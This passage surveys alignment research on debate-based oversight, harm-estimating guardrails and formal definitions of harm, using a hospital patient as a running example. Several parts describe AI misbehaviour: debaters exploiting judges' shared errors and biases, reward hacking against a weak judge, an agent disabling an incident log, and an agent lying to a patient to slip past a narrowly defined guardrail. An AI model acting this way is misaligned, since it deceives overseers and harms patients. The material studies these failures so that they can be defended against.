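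The safety case has a similar weakness. The system's research paper has to pass several separate debates before anyone uses it. If a false paper has a 10% chance of passing each debate, and the chances are independent, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing five. But if the false papers that pass are the ones that exploit a mistake all the judges share, they pass every debate, and the chance stays at 10%.

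AI judges often seem to make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-model juries from its five best small language models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model.

Debaters can also exploit the mistakes that judges share. In a 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The errors with random pixels were scattered, but the successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 4 as a 9. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts a similar pattern when AI systems do safety research, with optimisation leaving mainly the mistakes that human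 reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, who helped develop most of these protocols, looks for a way around mistakes that human judges share. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may then change the judge's answers by any rule that affects at most a fraction ε of questions. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size.

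It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring how reliable human judges are. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate into that 1%. Developers can see which questions the debates reach, but they would still have to assume that judges are reliable on those.

A reader of the post has the opposite worry, that Bob might have too much power, because the questions relevant to one dispute are a tiny share of all possible questions. For example, questions about whether nicotine cravings count against a patient's welfare surely make up less than 1% of what a hospital might ask, so Bob could rewrite every answer that matters to Mr. Benjamin.

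Another reader asks how anyone could measure ε when the right answers are unknown. One suggestion in the reply is to give a sample of questions to larger teams with more time and expertise. The other is to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little, so the safety margin depends on how high ε can go while the system remains useful.

No such rule helps if people's judgements would lead to the wrong answer even without shortcuts. Irving describes debate as a fast way to evaluate a much larger computation, in which people would judge every branch of every argument. If a systematic bias makes that full computation wrong, a perfect debate will reproduce its mistakes. His example is safety research, where people love to be optimistic about new schemes.

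### Experiments with people and models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AI debaters argued about a science-fiction story that the judges couldn't read, and human judges did better than model judges. Debate has tended to help when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, as in this set-up, but results are less consistent when everyone has the same information, according to the review of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

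Their own experiments used 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological topics. About half the participants began with a false belief about their topic. In the main condition, each person read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another condition a single AI adviser argued for one statement, and accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

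This is encouraging, but judges who became completely confused and guessed would also have gone from 41% to about 50%. Only the gain above 50%, about 8 points, is clear evidence that debate led judges to the truth. Group votes weighted by each judge's confidence did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Model judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to discuss a debate until they agreed, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Panels of seven were not significantly better than panels of three.

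Debaters can also win by exploiting a judge's cognitive biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI-written debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to bias how the judge read the rest. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. Ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, because the study kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six model judges, but training a debater to win would also select for tricks that work.

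The order of speakers mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Developers can deal with this by running each debate twice, once in each order, but the effects of long-windedness and jargon are harder to cancel out.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a training experiment in which a weaker model judged a stronger one's solutions to maths problems. Without debate, the stronger model learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the model was trained on the correct answers. In early runs, the critic won almost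 every time by writing at great length, so the researchers had to limit its word count.

A judge may find it easier to oversee a slightly stronger system than a much stronger one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Joshua Engels and colleagues' comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate, but success in every game fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

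### Is a good judge of facts a good judge of welfare?

All the accuracy figures come from questions with known answers, because researchers need the answers to score the judges. Nobody can score a verdict on Mr. Benjamin's welfare this way, so good results on detective stories or maths are only indirect evidence of how well judges would assess it.

Human judges are still relevant, because many disputes about welfare are partly about facts. Suppose Alice recommends letting Mr. Benjamin smoke because otherwise he will walk out with an unstable spine, and Bob replies that a stronger nicotine patch would keep him in bed. The judge could check Bob's claim against the ward's records, much as he checked whether 51 was prime. The two commentators on the case also disagreed partly about how quickly smoking causes harm, and a debate might well settle that.

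But Alice and Bob might agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a week of craving is worse for him than a slightly slower recovery. There is no simple check for that. Irving and colleagues note that narrowing a debate to a single consideration works perfectly when the considerations combine in a simple way, such as addition, but may not work otherwise. Philosophers disagree about whether pleasure, health and autonomy can be added together. Alice could argue that the options can't be compared, and judges are supposed to reward debaters who admit ignorance for good reasons. But if judges do this too readily, debates on every hard question will end in an admission of ignorance.

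Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. Buhl and colleagues' safety case excludes questions that involve value judgements, and they expect moral and emotional bias to be less of a problem in AI research than elsewhere. The case therefore doesn't cover most questions about welfare or harm.

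A hospital could avoid the problem by giving the judge the final say. The verdict would then be right by definition, but the system would be serving the judge's considered opinion, which may not match Mr. Benjamin's welfare. If the hospital wants an accurate verdict, it has to worry about mistakes its judges share. Nurses who have watched many smokers die may all give too little weight to a craving, and a vote among nine of them won't correct that. Adding smokers to the panel might help, but whoever decides how many to add will partly decide the verdict.

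## Can an estimate of harm keep an agent safe?

Developers can also leave a system's goals alone and check its actions instead. Before each action, a separate program called a *guardrail* estimates how likely the action is to cause harm, and blocks it if the estimate is too high. The hospital could put a guardrail on an AI agent that adjusts prescriptions, books scans and answers patients' questions. Even if the agent's goal were badly wrong, the guardrail could stop it from hurting anyone, as long as the estimates of harm were good enough.

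### A guarantee in three parts

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general form for such checks. They argue that testing can't justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss serious failures. A *Guaranteed Safe AI* system instead comes with a numerical guarantee, such as a proof that it never breaks a rule or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Three parts produce the guarantee:

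- The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain those effects are.
- The *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* works out whether the system meets the specification if the world model is right, and produces a proof or a bound that other people can check.

In the formal definition, the specification assigns a number to each combination of a system's behaviour, π, and a world model, m:

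ψ(π, m) ∈ [0, 1]

The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result is within a permitted range. For the hospital's agent, the number might be the probability that a patient receives a fatal dose within a year, and the permitted range might be anything below one in a million.

The specification has to say what counts as harm. This is easy for some narrow jobs. A DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens needs a list of those pathogens, and biologists can write one. But for household robots, the specification that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which leaves harm undefined. They discuss the difficulty in more detail for a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed. The developers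 could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about whether anyone was harmed in borderline cases.

A developer could use a proxy for harm that is easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can match people's judgements in normal situations but stop matching them once a system optimises for it, so a specification for a system that plans well may have to be highly accurate. They reply, fairly, that nearly every approach to AI safety needs some formal statement of what a system should do. They also point out that outsiders can read and dispute a written specification more easily than a trained network. But the guarantee covers only what is in the specification, so if the hospital's definition of harm leaves out addiction, the agent can get patients addicted to painkillers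 and still have a valid certificate.

### The most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work on the verifier. Their design represents harm as a variable, H, which is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The system learns to predict H from data, so nobody has to write down a definition of harm. The data might include direct observations of harm, or a language model might judge each outcome, "perhaps unreliably". Whoever keeps these records still has to solve the measurement problem, because the design needs some process that produces information about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave building that process to future work.

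The paper does address uncertainty about which theory of the world is correct. It compares the problem to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data, though only one of them is right. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the member who is right may be outvoted. Acting on the most pessimistic member's estimate would be safe, but somebody nearly always has a far-fetched reason to expect disaster. The guardrail therefore shortlists reasonably plausible theories and uses the highest estimate of harm among them.

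To make the list, it ranks the theories i₁, i₂, i₃ and so on by their probability given the data. The theory in place *n* stays on the list if:

P(iₙ | data) ≥ α × [P(i₁ | data) + … + P(iₙ | data)]

A small α makes a long list. Let P(i\*) be the probability that the system gave the true theory before it saw any data. Proposition 4.5 in the paper states that if α < δ × P(i\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ:

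P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ highest P(harm | action, theory) on the list

This holds for every action at every step because the true theory generated the data, so the data rarely count heavily against it. The chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. While its probability stays above that level, it is also above α, so the theory stays on the list. The highest estimate on the list is then at least as high as the true theory's.

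Suppose the agent wants to double Mr. Benjamin's dose of painkiller. The guardrail considers four theories about him, which started out equally likely:

| Theory | Probability after the data | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 60% | 1% |
| He breaks the drug down slowly | 25% | 2% |
| It interacts with his heart medicine | 11% | 30% |
| His kidneys are failing | 4% | 90% |

The average estimate, weighted by probability, is 8%. With α at 0.1, the first three theories are on the list and the guardrail uses 30%. If it blocks anything above 10%, it blocks an action that it would have allowed had it used the average.

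But an α of 0.1 doesn't guarantee much. Each theory started with a probability of 25%, so δ has to be more than 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4, and the bound holds with a probability of less than 60%. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0125. The list then includes the theory that the patient's kidneys are failing, and the estimate of harm rises to 90%. With a million theories instead of four, α would have to be below 0.00000005, and any theory that the data hadn't nearly ruled out could block the action.

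The proof also assumes that the true theory is among those under consideration and that the system can calculate the probabilities. In practice, a neural network would have to approximate them. Bengio and colleagues list the errors in that approximation as an open problem, along with how to avoid greatly overestimating harm.

### A slot machine that explodes

They tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with 10 arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and its reward is the number of present features that are on a hidden list, plus random noise. If a reward exceeds a threshold, roughly the best arm's average reward, the machine explodes and the game ends. Otherwise the game lasts up to 25 steps. High rewards were made dangerous to represent cases where profit conflicts with safety.

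The agent sees the arms' features and learns from the payoffs which ones matter. It tends to choose arms that it expects to pay well. Before each choice, a guardrail removes every arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a threshold, and if no arms are left the game ends. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each of several thresholds and compared four guardrails:

| Estimate of harm | Result |
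|---|---|
| True probability (a "cheating" guardrail) | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 10% |
| Average over all theories | No deaths at low thresholds; at higher ones, frequent deaths and usually less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Highest on the shortlist | With α near 0, few deaths and little reward; with α near 1, frequent deaths and, up to a point, more reward |
| One theory that scores highest on plausibility times harm | About as cautious as the shortlist with a low α |

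Even the cheating guardrail does badly at 10%, because an agent that accepts a 10% risk at each of 25 steps will probably die at one of them. The theory-times-harm guardrail comes from a simpler proposition, which assumes all the data are independent draws from one unchanging source. That isn't true here, because the agent changes its choices as it learns.

The shortlist didn't clearly beat the plain average. With α in the middle of its range, it performed similarly, and it sometimes produced both more deaths and less reward. When α was large, it usually underestimated the danger of arms with a 50% chance of exploding and overestimated the danger of safer ones. The proposition doesn't rule this out, because its guarantee depends on a very small α. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005, and any α above 0.001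 guarantees nothing. An α small enough to give a useful guarantee probably makes the guardrail block nearly everything.

The experiment also assumes that harm is measured perfectly. An explosion is a payoff above a known number, and the program reads every payoff directly. The only uncertainty is about how the machine works, so these results can't show how the method would perform with records that may contain errors, such as those filled in at the end of a shift on a busy hospital ward.

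### Harm that happened and harm in the log

Suppose the hospital's data about harm come from an incident log. Two theories agree about everything except what an entry means. According to theory A, an entry appears when a patient has come to harm. According to theory B, an entry appears when the recording process registers harm, whatever happened to the patient. As long as staff record every harm correctly, both theories predict exactly the same entries, so the data can't favour either of them:

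P(A | data) / P(B | data) = P(A) / P(B)

If A starts out twice as likely as B, it is still twice as likely after a million correct entries. This differs from ordinary uncertainty, which more data would reduce.

Once the recording fails, the data count against theory A, the one the hospital wants the system to believe. Suppose the agent switches off the log before a procedure that is very likely to hurt the patient. Theory A gives a 90% chance of an entry, and theory B gives no chance of one. When no entry appears, the odds shift tenfold towards B, from 2:1 in favour of A to 5:1 against. After two more such cases, they are 500:1 against. The system's best theory then implies that switching off the log prevents harm.

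Bengio and colleagues offer a partial remedy. If α is small enough, both theories will almost certainly be on the shortlist while the recording works, and the guardrail uses the higher of their harm estimates. So if theory A counts tampering with the log as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt, before it produces any misleading data. This is clever because the system doesn't have to find out which theory is right.

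However, the remedy depends on the log having been accurate up to that point. If nurses don't think of nicotine withdrawal as harm, they will leave it out from the first day. Each omission is evidence against any theory on which withdrawal harms patients, and those theories may drop off the list before the agent has done anything. The guardrail then learns an ordinary systematic error, even though nobody tampered with the log.

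### A predictor with nothing to gain

The program that estimates harm might itself be dangerous. If it had preferences about what happened next, it could report low estimates for the actions it favoured. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can train a predictor without such preferences, a design they call Scientist AI. Several of them work at LawZero, an AI safety organisation that Bengio founded.

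The training data distinguish facts from claims. A measured blood pressure goes in as a fact, but a leaflet that calls nicotine patches harmless goes in as "the leaflet claimed that patches are harmless". The predictor has to explain why someone would write that, and one possible explanation is that the claim is true. This is meant to let the predictor learn about the world without picking up the writers' habits and goals. It trains on a fixed set of data, and its only task is to match the probabilities that follow from those data and its starting assumptions. Developers never reward it for what happens after somebody uses its answers. Separate code that people can inspect does any planning. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would increase the probability of harm too much compared with staying silent. So far this is a specification, and the 2026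 paper gives requirements for sorting facts from claims but no finished method.

The harm to avoid is again a yes-or-no event, H. A predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with never answering anything. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(p / (1 − p)), so going from 1% to 2% is an increase of about 0.7. The argument then has three steps:

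1. Causing a serious harm takes many underestimates of harm that fit together.
2. Among predictors that fit the training data equally well, very few make errors in such a pattern.
3. Training gives no reward for the consequences of an answer, so it has no particular reason to find those few.

This leads to the main theorem, which bounds the chance of a dangerous predictor at any stage of training:

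P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

All possible predictors can be grouped by how well they fit the training data. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

To suggest how small R could be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that seriously damages the mental health of 100 users. This might take 100 wrong safety verdicts per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors make any one of those errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the figure illustrative. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the figure does, and a predictor that wrongly considers flattery harmless could make all 10,000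 errors for that one reason. In an appendix, they acknowledge that the sparsity argument can fail if the harmful errors barely affect the fit to the data.

Nobody can calculate C or R directly. If C exists, the proof takes only a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends almost entirely on informal reasons for thinking that both numbers are small. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors at a given level of fit. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

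The paper covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself. It doesn't cover errors from too little data or computing power, people who misuse the predictor, hostile queries, manipulated data, groups of interacting predictors, or AI agents that developers build on top of it. Knowledge that the network contains but can't express in words remains a partly unsolved problem. The guarantee is also limited to what the data support, so even a flawless predictor will miss a hazard if the data contain too little information about it. And even with perfect predictions, the developers have to assume or check separately that many small, acceptable risks won't add up to an unacceptable one.

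### Does the definition of harm have to be good?

Designers choose the event H. Bengio and colleagues call how to define it a very difficult normative question and don't try to settle it. They say that a definition that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but that H "does not need to be perfect for our purposes", because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis.

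This is nearly right about the predictor. Training never rewards the predictor for making H more or less likely, so nothing pushes it towards the gaps in H's definition. The theorem also has the same form whatever H is. One small exception is that training has to include enough questions about H, so the choice of H affects which questions the predictor is trained on, though not which answers are rewarded.

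The guardrail, however, will often be checking a system that does optimise. Suppose H is "a patient suffers a physical injury", and the hospital has told its agent to stop patients from walking out. The agent proposes telling Mr. Benjamin, falsely, that he will lose his insurance if he leaves. The predictor accurately estimates that this is unlikely to injure him, so the guardrail allows it. An agent that searches through thousands of plans will tend to find those whose harms the definition omits. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues listed a closely related problem as open: how to make sure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. The later paper leaves agents for future work. An imperfect H affects only the guardrail, but patients depend on the guardrail for protection.

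A vague definition does less damage than an incomplete one, because the predictor can divide its probability among several readings of H. If it assigns a 20% probability to the reading on which "harm" includes being lied to, its estimate of harm for a plan that relies on a lie will be at least 20%, which is probably enough to block the plan. This works only for readings that the words allow, and no reading of "physical injury" covers a lie about insurance. The paper's case for accurate predictions also applies only to statements that are definitely true or false. If Wingårdh is right about counterfactual harm, a statement like "Mr. Benjamin would have been better off otherwise" is often neither definitely true nor definitely false.

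The theorem is reassuring only when H requires many coordinated errors, so it would be less reassuring if the designers instead chose a very broad event, such as "somebody ends up worse off". If one wrong answer about a dose is enough to cause H, the rough calculation that gave 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ gives 1%. The paper's examples are mostly large and elaborate harms, such as a system copying itself to an outside server or gaining control of a great deal of money. An imperfect definition may well be good enough for these, since people will mostly agree on whether a system has copied itself. The claim is much weaker for everyday harm to a patient, where a single mistake can be enough and people disagree about what counts as harm.

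### Formal definitions of harm

Even "the patient dies" can be a poor choice of H. Richens and colleagues compare two treatments that both raise survival from 50% to 80%, though the second kills some patients who would have lived untreated. If patients go untreated when the guardrail withholds a recommendation, recommending either treatment makes H less likely, so the guardrail approves both.

Richens and colleagues' formula tells the two treatments apart. After an action *a* with outcome *y*, it considers each outcome y\* that the default action might have produced, and adds up how much better off the person would have been:

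harm = Σ P(y\* under the default | a, y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

U is the person's utility, here 1 for survival and 0 for death. Replacing negative differences with zero keeps gains for some patients from cancelling out losses for others. A matching formula gives the benefit, and Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility. With no treatment as the default, the first treatment has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, and the second has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so both gain 0.3 overall. An agent can then subtract λ times the expected harm from the expected utility, where a larger λ makes it avoid harm more strongly. If λ is 1, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second 0.7.

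A designer could build this into H by defining H as "a patient dies who would otherwise have lived". But no incident log records whether the patient would otherwise have lived, so somebody would have to make a causal judgement about every death, and the guardrail would learn from those judgements.

Beckers and colleagues define harm as a yes-or-no matter, so their definition fits the guardrails' H more directly. An action harms somebody if the outcome is worse for them than a default level of utility, and if the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, they ask what would have happened under the alternative, but they allow the analyst to hold some other facts as they actually were. This is meant for cases of *preemption*, where one cause produces a bad outcome before another would have. If a thief steals Bob's golf clubs a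 moment before a second thief would have, Bob is no worse off than he would have been otherwise, but most people would still say that the first thief harmed him.

One of their examples has a similar structure. A self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car on a motorway. Its rules allow a human driver 10 seconds to take over, so it doesn't alert its driver, Bob. It steers into the safety fence, and Bob is injured. His utility is 0.5. It would have been 0 if the car had done nothing and hit the stationary car, and 1 if he had been unhurt.

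| Definition | What the fence gets compared with | Did the car harm Bob? |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, basic formula, default of doing nothing | Hitting the stationary car: 0 | No |
| Richens and colleagues, direct effects only | No fence and, as actually happened, no collision: 1 | Yes, by 0.5 |
| Beckers and colleagues, default utility 1 | The same: 1 | Yes, but not "strictly" |
| Beckers and colleagues, if the car could have alerted Bob | Bob steers round the stationary car, as he says he could have: 1 | Yes, strictly |

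Strict harm also requires that the alternative would not actually have turned out worse. The manufacturer can therefore admit that the car harmed Bob and argue that the harm was justified. Bob can reply that the manufacturer left out the best option.

Richens and colleagues' "direct effects" version leaves out whichever consequences of an action the analyst chooses, in this case that hitting the fence prevented a worse crash. They use two examples to show why both this version and the basic formula are necessary. In the first, a thief steals one dollar from a man, which stops another thief from taking two. In the second, a woman shoots a captive to save him from being tortured to death. The two cases have the same causal structure, but Richens and colleagues want to count the theft as harm and the shooting as no harm, so they use the direct version for the theft and the basic formula for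 the shooting. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the analyst a lot of freedom to tailor the result.

Their own definition requires a similar choice, because somebody has to set the default utility. They would say that a customer who doesn't tip harms an American waiter, who can expect a tip, but not a waiter in a European country where nobody expects one, even if the causes and utilities are identical. Richens and colleagues' default action can also give the wrong result. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them does no harm by definition, even when the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. Making "no treatment" the default would fix this, but then a doctor who neglects to treat a dying patient does no harm.

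Dalrymple and colleagues, including Halpern, give a version of the default-utility definition as a starting point for safety specifications. They say applying it in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

The choice of definition would change what a guardrail does on the motorway. If it blocks every action that harms Bob in Beckers and colleagues' broad sense, it has to block steering into the fence. It also has to block doing nothing, which would harm him even in the strict sense, so no permitted action is left. When that happened in the slot-machine experiment, the game ended, but a car with every action blocked keeps moving and hits the stationary car. If the guardrail blocks only strict harm, it allows steering into the fence, unless alerting Bob counts as an option. If it does, the verdict depends on whether Bob could have steered round the stationary car in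 less than eight seconds.

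## Where does the difficulty go, and what is lost from view?

All the designs so far leave the measurement problem to somebody or something else, such as a nurse with a form, an idealised patient or an incident log. This can be sensible, as when a hospital with no machine for measuring pain asks the patient, who is in a much better position to know. But someone reading a long proof about debates or guardrails can easily miss who now has to do the measuring.

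The difficulty can also move to how principles are interpreted or how they are chosen. In Constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, a language model gives feedback based on written principles, so the target depends on how that model interprets words like "harmful". *A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) proposes aligning AI systems with whatever principles come out of a fair process among people who disagree about what is valuable.

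| Where the problem goes | One proposal | The new question | Who would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user who types the numbers | MedEthEx | How much harm would it do to accept this refusal, from –2 to +2? | The healthcare worker on duty |
| A hypothetical deliberation | Coherent extrapolated volition | What would people want if they knew more and had thought longer? | The AI system, using a procedure its programmers chose |
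| A model of human error | Inverse reinforcement learning | Which of this person's choices are mistakes? | The engineer who writes the model |
| A judge | Debate | Is this one small claim true? | A human rater, or a model that imitates one |
| The process that records harm | Bengio and colleagues' guardrail | Does an entry mean that somebody came to harm? | The staff who fill in the log |
| The prior or hypothesis class | Oesterheld's formula | How likely is each possible goal before any evidence comes in? | Whoever picks the prior |
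| Ordinary language | Constitutional AI | Does "harmful" cover this case? | The language model that applies the principles |
| A political procedure | Gabriel and Keeling's fair processes | Which process is fair, and who takes part? | Whoever has the power to set it up |

Many designs belong in several rows. For example, the guardrail needs a prior as well as a log, and a debate judge has to interpret ordinary words. The people in the last column also know very different things. The healthcare worker has met the patient, while whoever picks Oesterheld's prior may never have been on a ward.

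### Is it a fault to move the problem?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, finds that approaches across alignment research move the problem elsewhere. Reward models, preference data and written principles move it to the specification. He makes similar points about learning from behaviour and about Guaranteed Safe AI. He also writes that responding to a badly behaved group of agents by aligning the group "shifts rather than eliminates the problem", because the group still has to deal with people and institutions.

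For the claim that combining people's preferences also relocates the problem, he cites Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. Their main example is a program that decides whether a social media company should remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. One simple way to score the options uses plus and minus signs:

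| | Naked child | Public domain | Historical document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the photograph | + | neutral | – |
| Keep it | – | + | + |

If the program counts plus signs, keeping the photograph wins by two to one. If it instead judges each option by a single consideration, say removal by history and keeping by the child's nakedness, both options get a minus. A rule that requires two plus signs permits only keeping the photograph, and a rule that rejects any option with a minus permits neither. The scores are the same under every rule, so more accurate scoring wouldn't settle which rule to use.

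Baum and Slavkovik argue that a company that asks its users instead of choosing a rule itself must still decide whose views count, how to collect and measure them, and how to combine them. They build on *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by a different Baum, Seth Baum. In their view, replacing moral theory with votes moves the moral choices elsewhere, often to where outsiders can't see them.

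Großmann reports this correctly, but Baum and Slavkovik draw a milder conclusion than he does about alignment as a whole. They don't want designers to stop combining people's views. They want them to state their assumptions and let others challenge and revise them. (Großmann and Kevin Baum work at the same German research centre and have written together, so their agreement is not quite independent support.)

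Großmann responds briefly to Gabriel and Keeling. He considers fair processes more plausible than a single correct set of values, but says that they move the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. This is true, but it isn't yet an objection, because most useful research moves a problem and he gives no way to tell when doing so helps.

### A test for progress

In computer science, a *reduction* turns one problem into another, so that anyone who can solve the new problem can also solve the old one. For example, anyone who can sort a list of numbers can find its median by sorting the list and reading off the middle. A valid reduction can still be useless. Somebody could check whether a number is even by finding all its prime factors and looking for a 2, but this replaces a trivial problem with one that can be extremely hard.

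Three questions help to separate the useful moves from the useless ones:

- *Is the new problem easier?* Sorting a list is easy, and factoring a large number is not.
- *Can anyone check the solution?* Factoring does well here, because anyone can multiply the factors together and see whether they give the original number.
- *Does it tolerate error?* If two neighbours in the sorted list are the wrong way round, the median is still right or nearly right. If one digit of a factor is wrong, the factor is worthless.

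A computer scientist would also want a proof that answering the new question also answers the old one. Alignment proposals can rarely provide one for welfare, because welfare has no agreed definition. So a relocation can pass this test and still lead to the wrong quantity.

Debate does well on the first question. Dividing 51 by 3 is much easier than counting primes, and checking one entry in the ward's records is easier than assessing a whole treatment plan. Other people can repeat such checks. But a judge deciding whether a week of craving is worse than a slower recovery can only compare answers with other judges. Adding judges corrects random errors but not errors they all share. Debate therefore makes real progress on the factual parts of a dispute about welfare, but not much on the rest.

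Hypothetical deliberation does badly because nobody can currently work out what Mr. Benjamin would want after a thousand years of reflection, which is harder than finding out what he wants today. Nobody has an independent way to check the answer, or knows how inaccurate a first version could be and still correct itself. The proposal might pass later if AI systems become much better than people at this kind of prediction, but there would still be no independent way to check their answers.

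A political procedure does better than Großmann's reply suggests. Two popular alignment targets are to follow human intentions and to be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling argue that both give too little guidance to systems that work in many settings and affect many people, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify a system to those people. They argue that principles from a fair process can meet that need and can vary with the context.

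Defining a fair process looks easier than finding the right values. Patients, nurses and insurers who will never agree on how to weigh health against autonomy may well agree that a committee on smoking should include a smoker. A fair process is also easier to check, because an outsider can find out who sat on the committee, what they knew and who paid them, but has no comparable way to find out whether a value is correct. If the committee gets a rule wrong, patients can complain and the committee can change it at the next meeting, at least as long as the harm is reversible.

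There is some evidence that such processes can work. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested a thought experiment associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Across five studies with 2,508 participants, people behind this "veil" more often chose principles for AI that put the worst-off first, and more often stood by them on reflection. Concern for fairness, rather than political views or attitudes to risk, explained the difference.

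So a process can change what people choose, for reasons many would call good. But the studies can't show that the veil is the right process, since the researchers picked it. The veil also doesn't remove the need for measurement, because a system that puts the worst-off first has to know who they are. On Mr. Benjamin's ward, the worst-off patient could be the man in nicotine withdrawal or the woman in the next bed with asthma, and somebody has to compare them.

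*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* proposes putting less effort into involving people in training and more into making AI systems answerable to those they make decisions about. Its model is the public health official, whose decisions people usually accept because elected bodies oversee the office and the official can give reasons that people can contest. This gives the people affected a way to catch mistakes, though it doesn't make the original question any easier.

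### What drops out of sight

When a nurse, a judge or a committee has the job of measuring, the choices made before and after the measurement are easy to overlook. Usually somebody has already chosen what to measure. MedEthEx's users score harm, benefit and autonomy because its designers chose those three duties, so a worker who cares about honesty has nowhere to enter it.

The question of whose interests count is just as easy to overlook. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, asks in passing how much a chimpanzee is worth, and few designs contain an answer. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent can buy eggs from 400 caged hens or 400 cage-free hens. The cage-free eggs cost more, which leaves less for other food and lowers patients' welfare by 2 units in total, while each hen gains 1 unit. If hens count for nothing, the agent buys the caged hens' eggs. If a unit of a hen's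 welfare counts for more than 0.5% (2/400) of a unit of a patient's, it buys the cage-free eggs. Measuring every hen's welfare perfectly wouldn't supply that weight. A vote among patients would supply one, but the hens would have no part in it.

Seth Baum raises the same question about future generations and about AI systems themselves. He thinks such choices may matter more than whether to combine people's views at all, because some of the options could lead to catastrophe and other approaches to AI ethics face the same choices. If digital minds are possible, they would be easy to copy, so a system that adds up welfare could raise the total by making more of whichever minds score well. Leaving digital minds out would avoid this but risk ignoring an enormous number of beings that can suffer.

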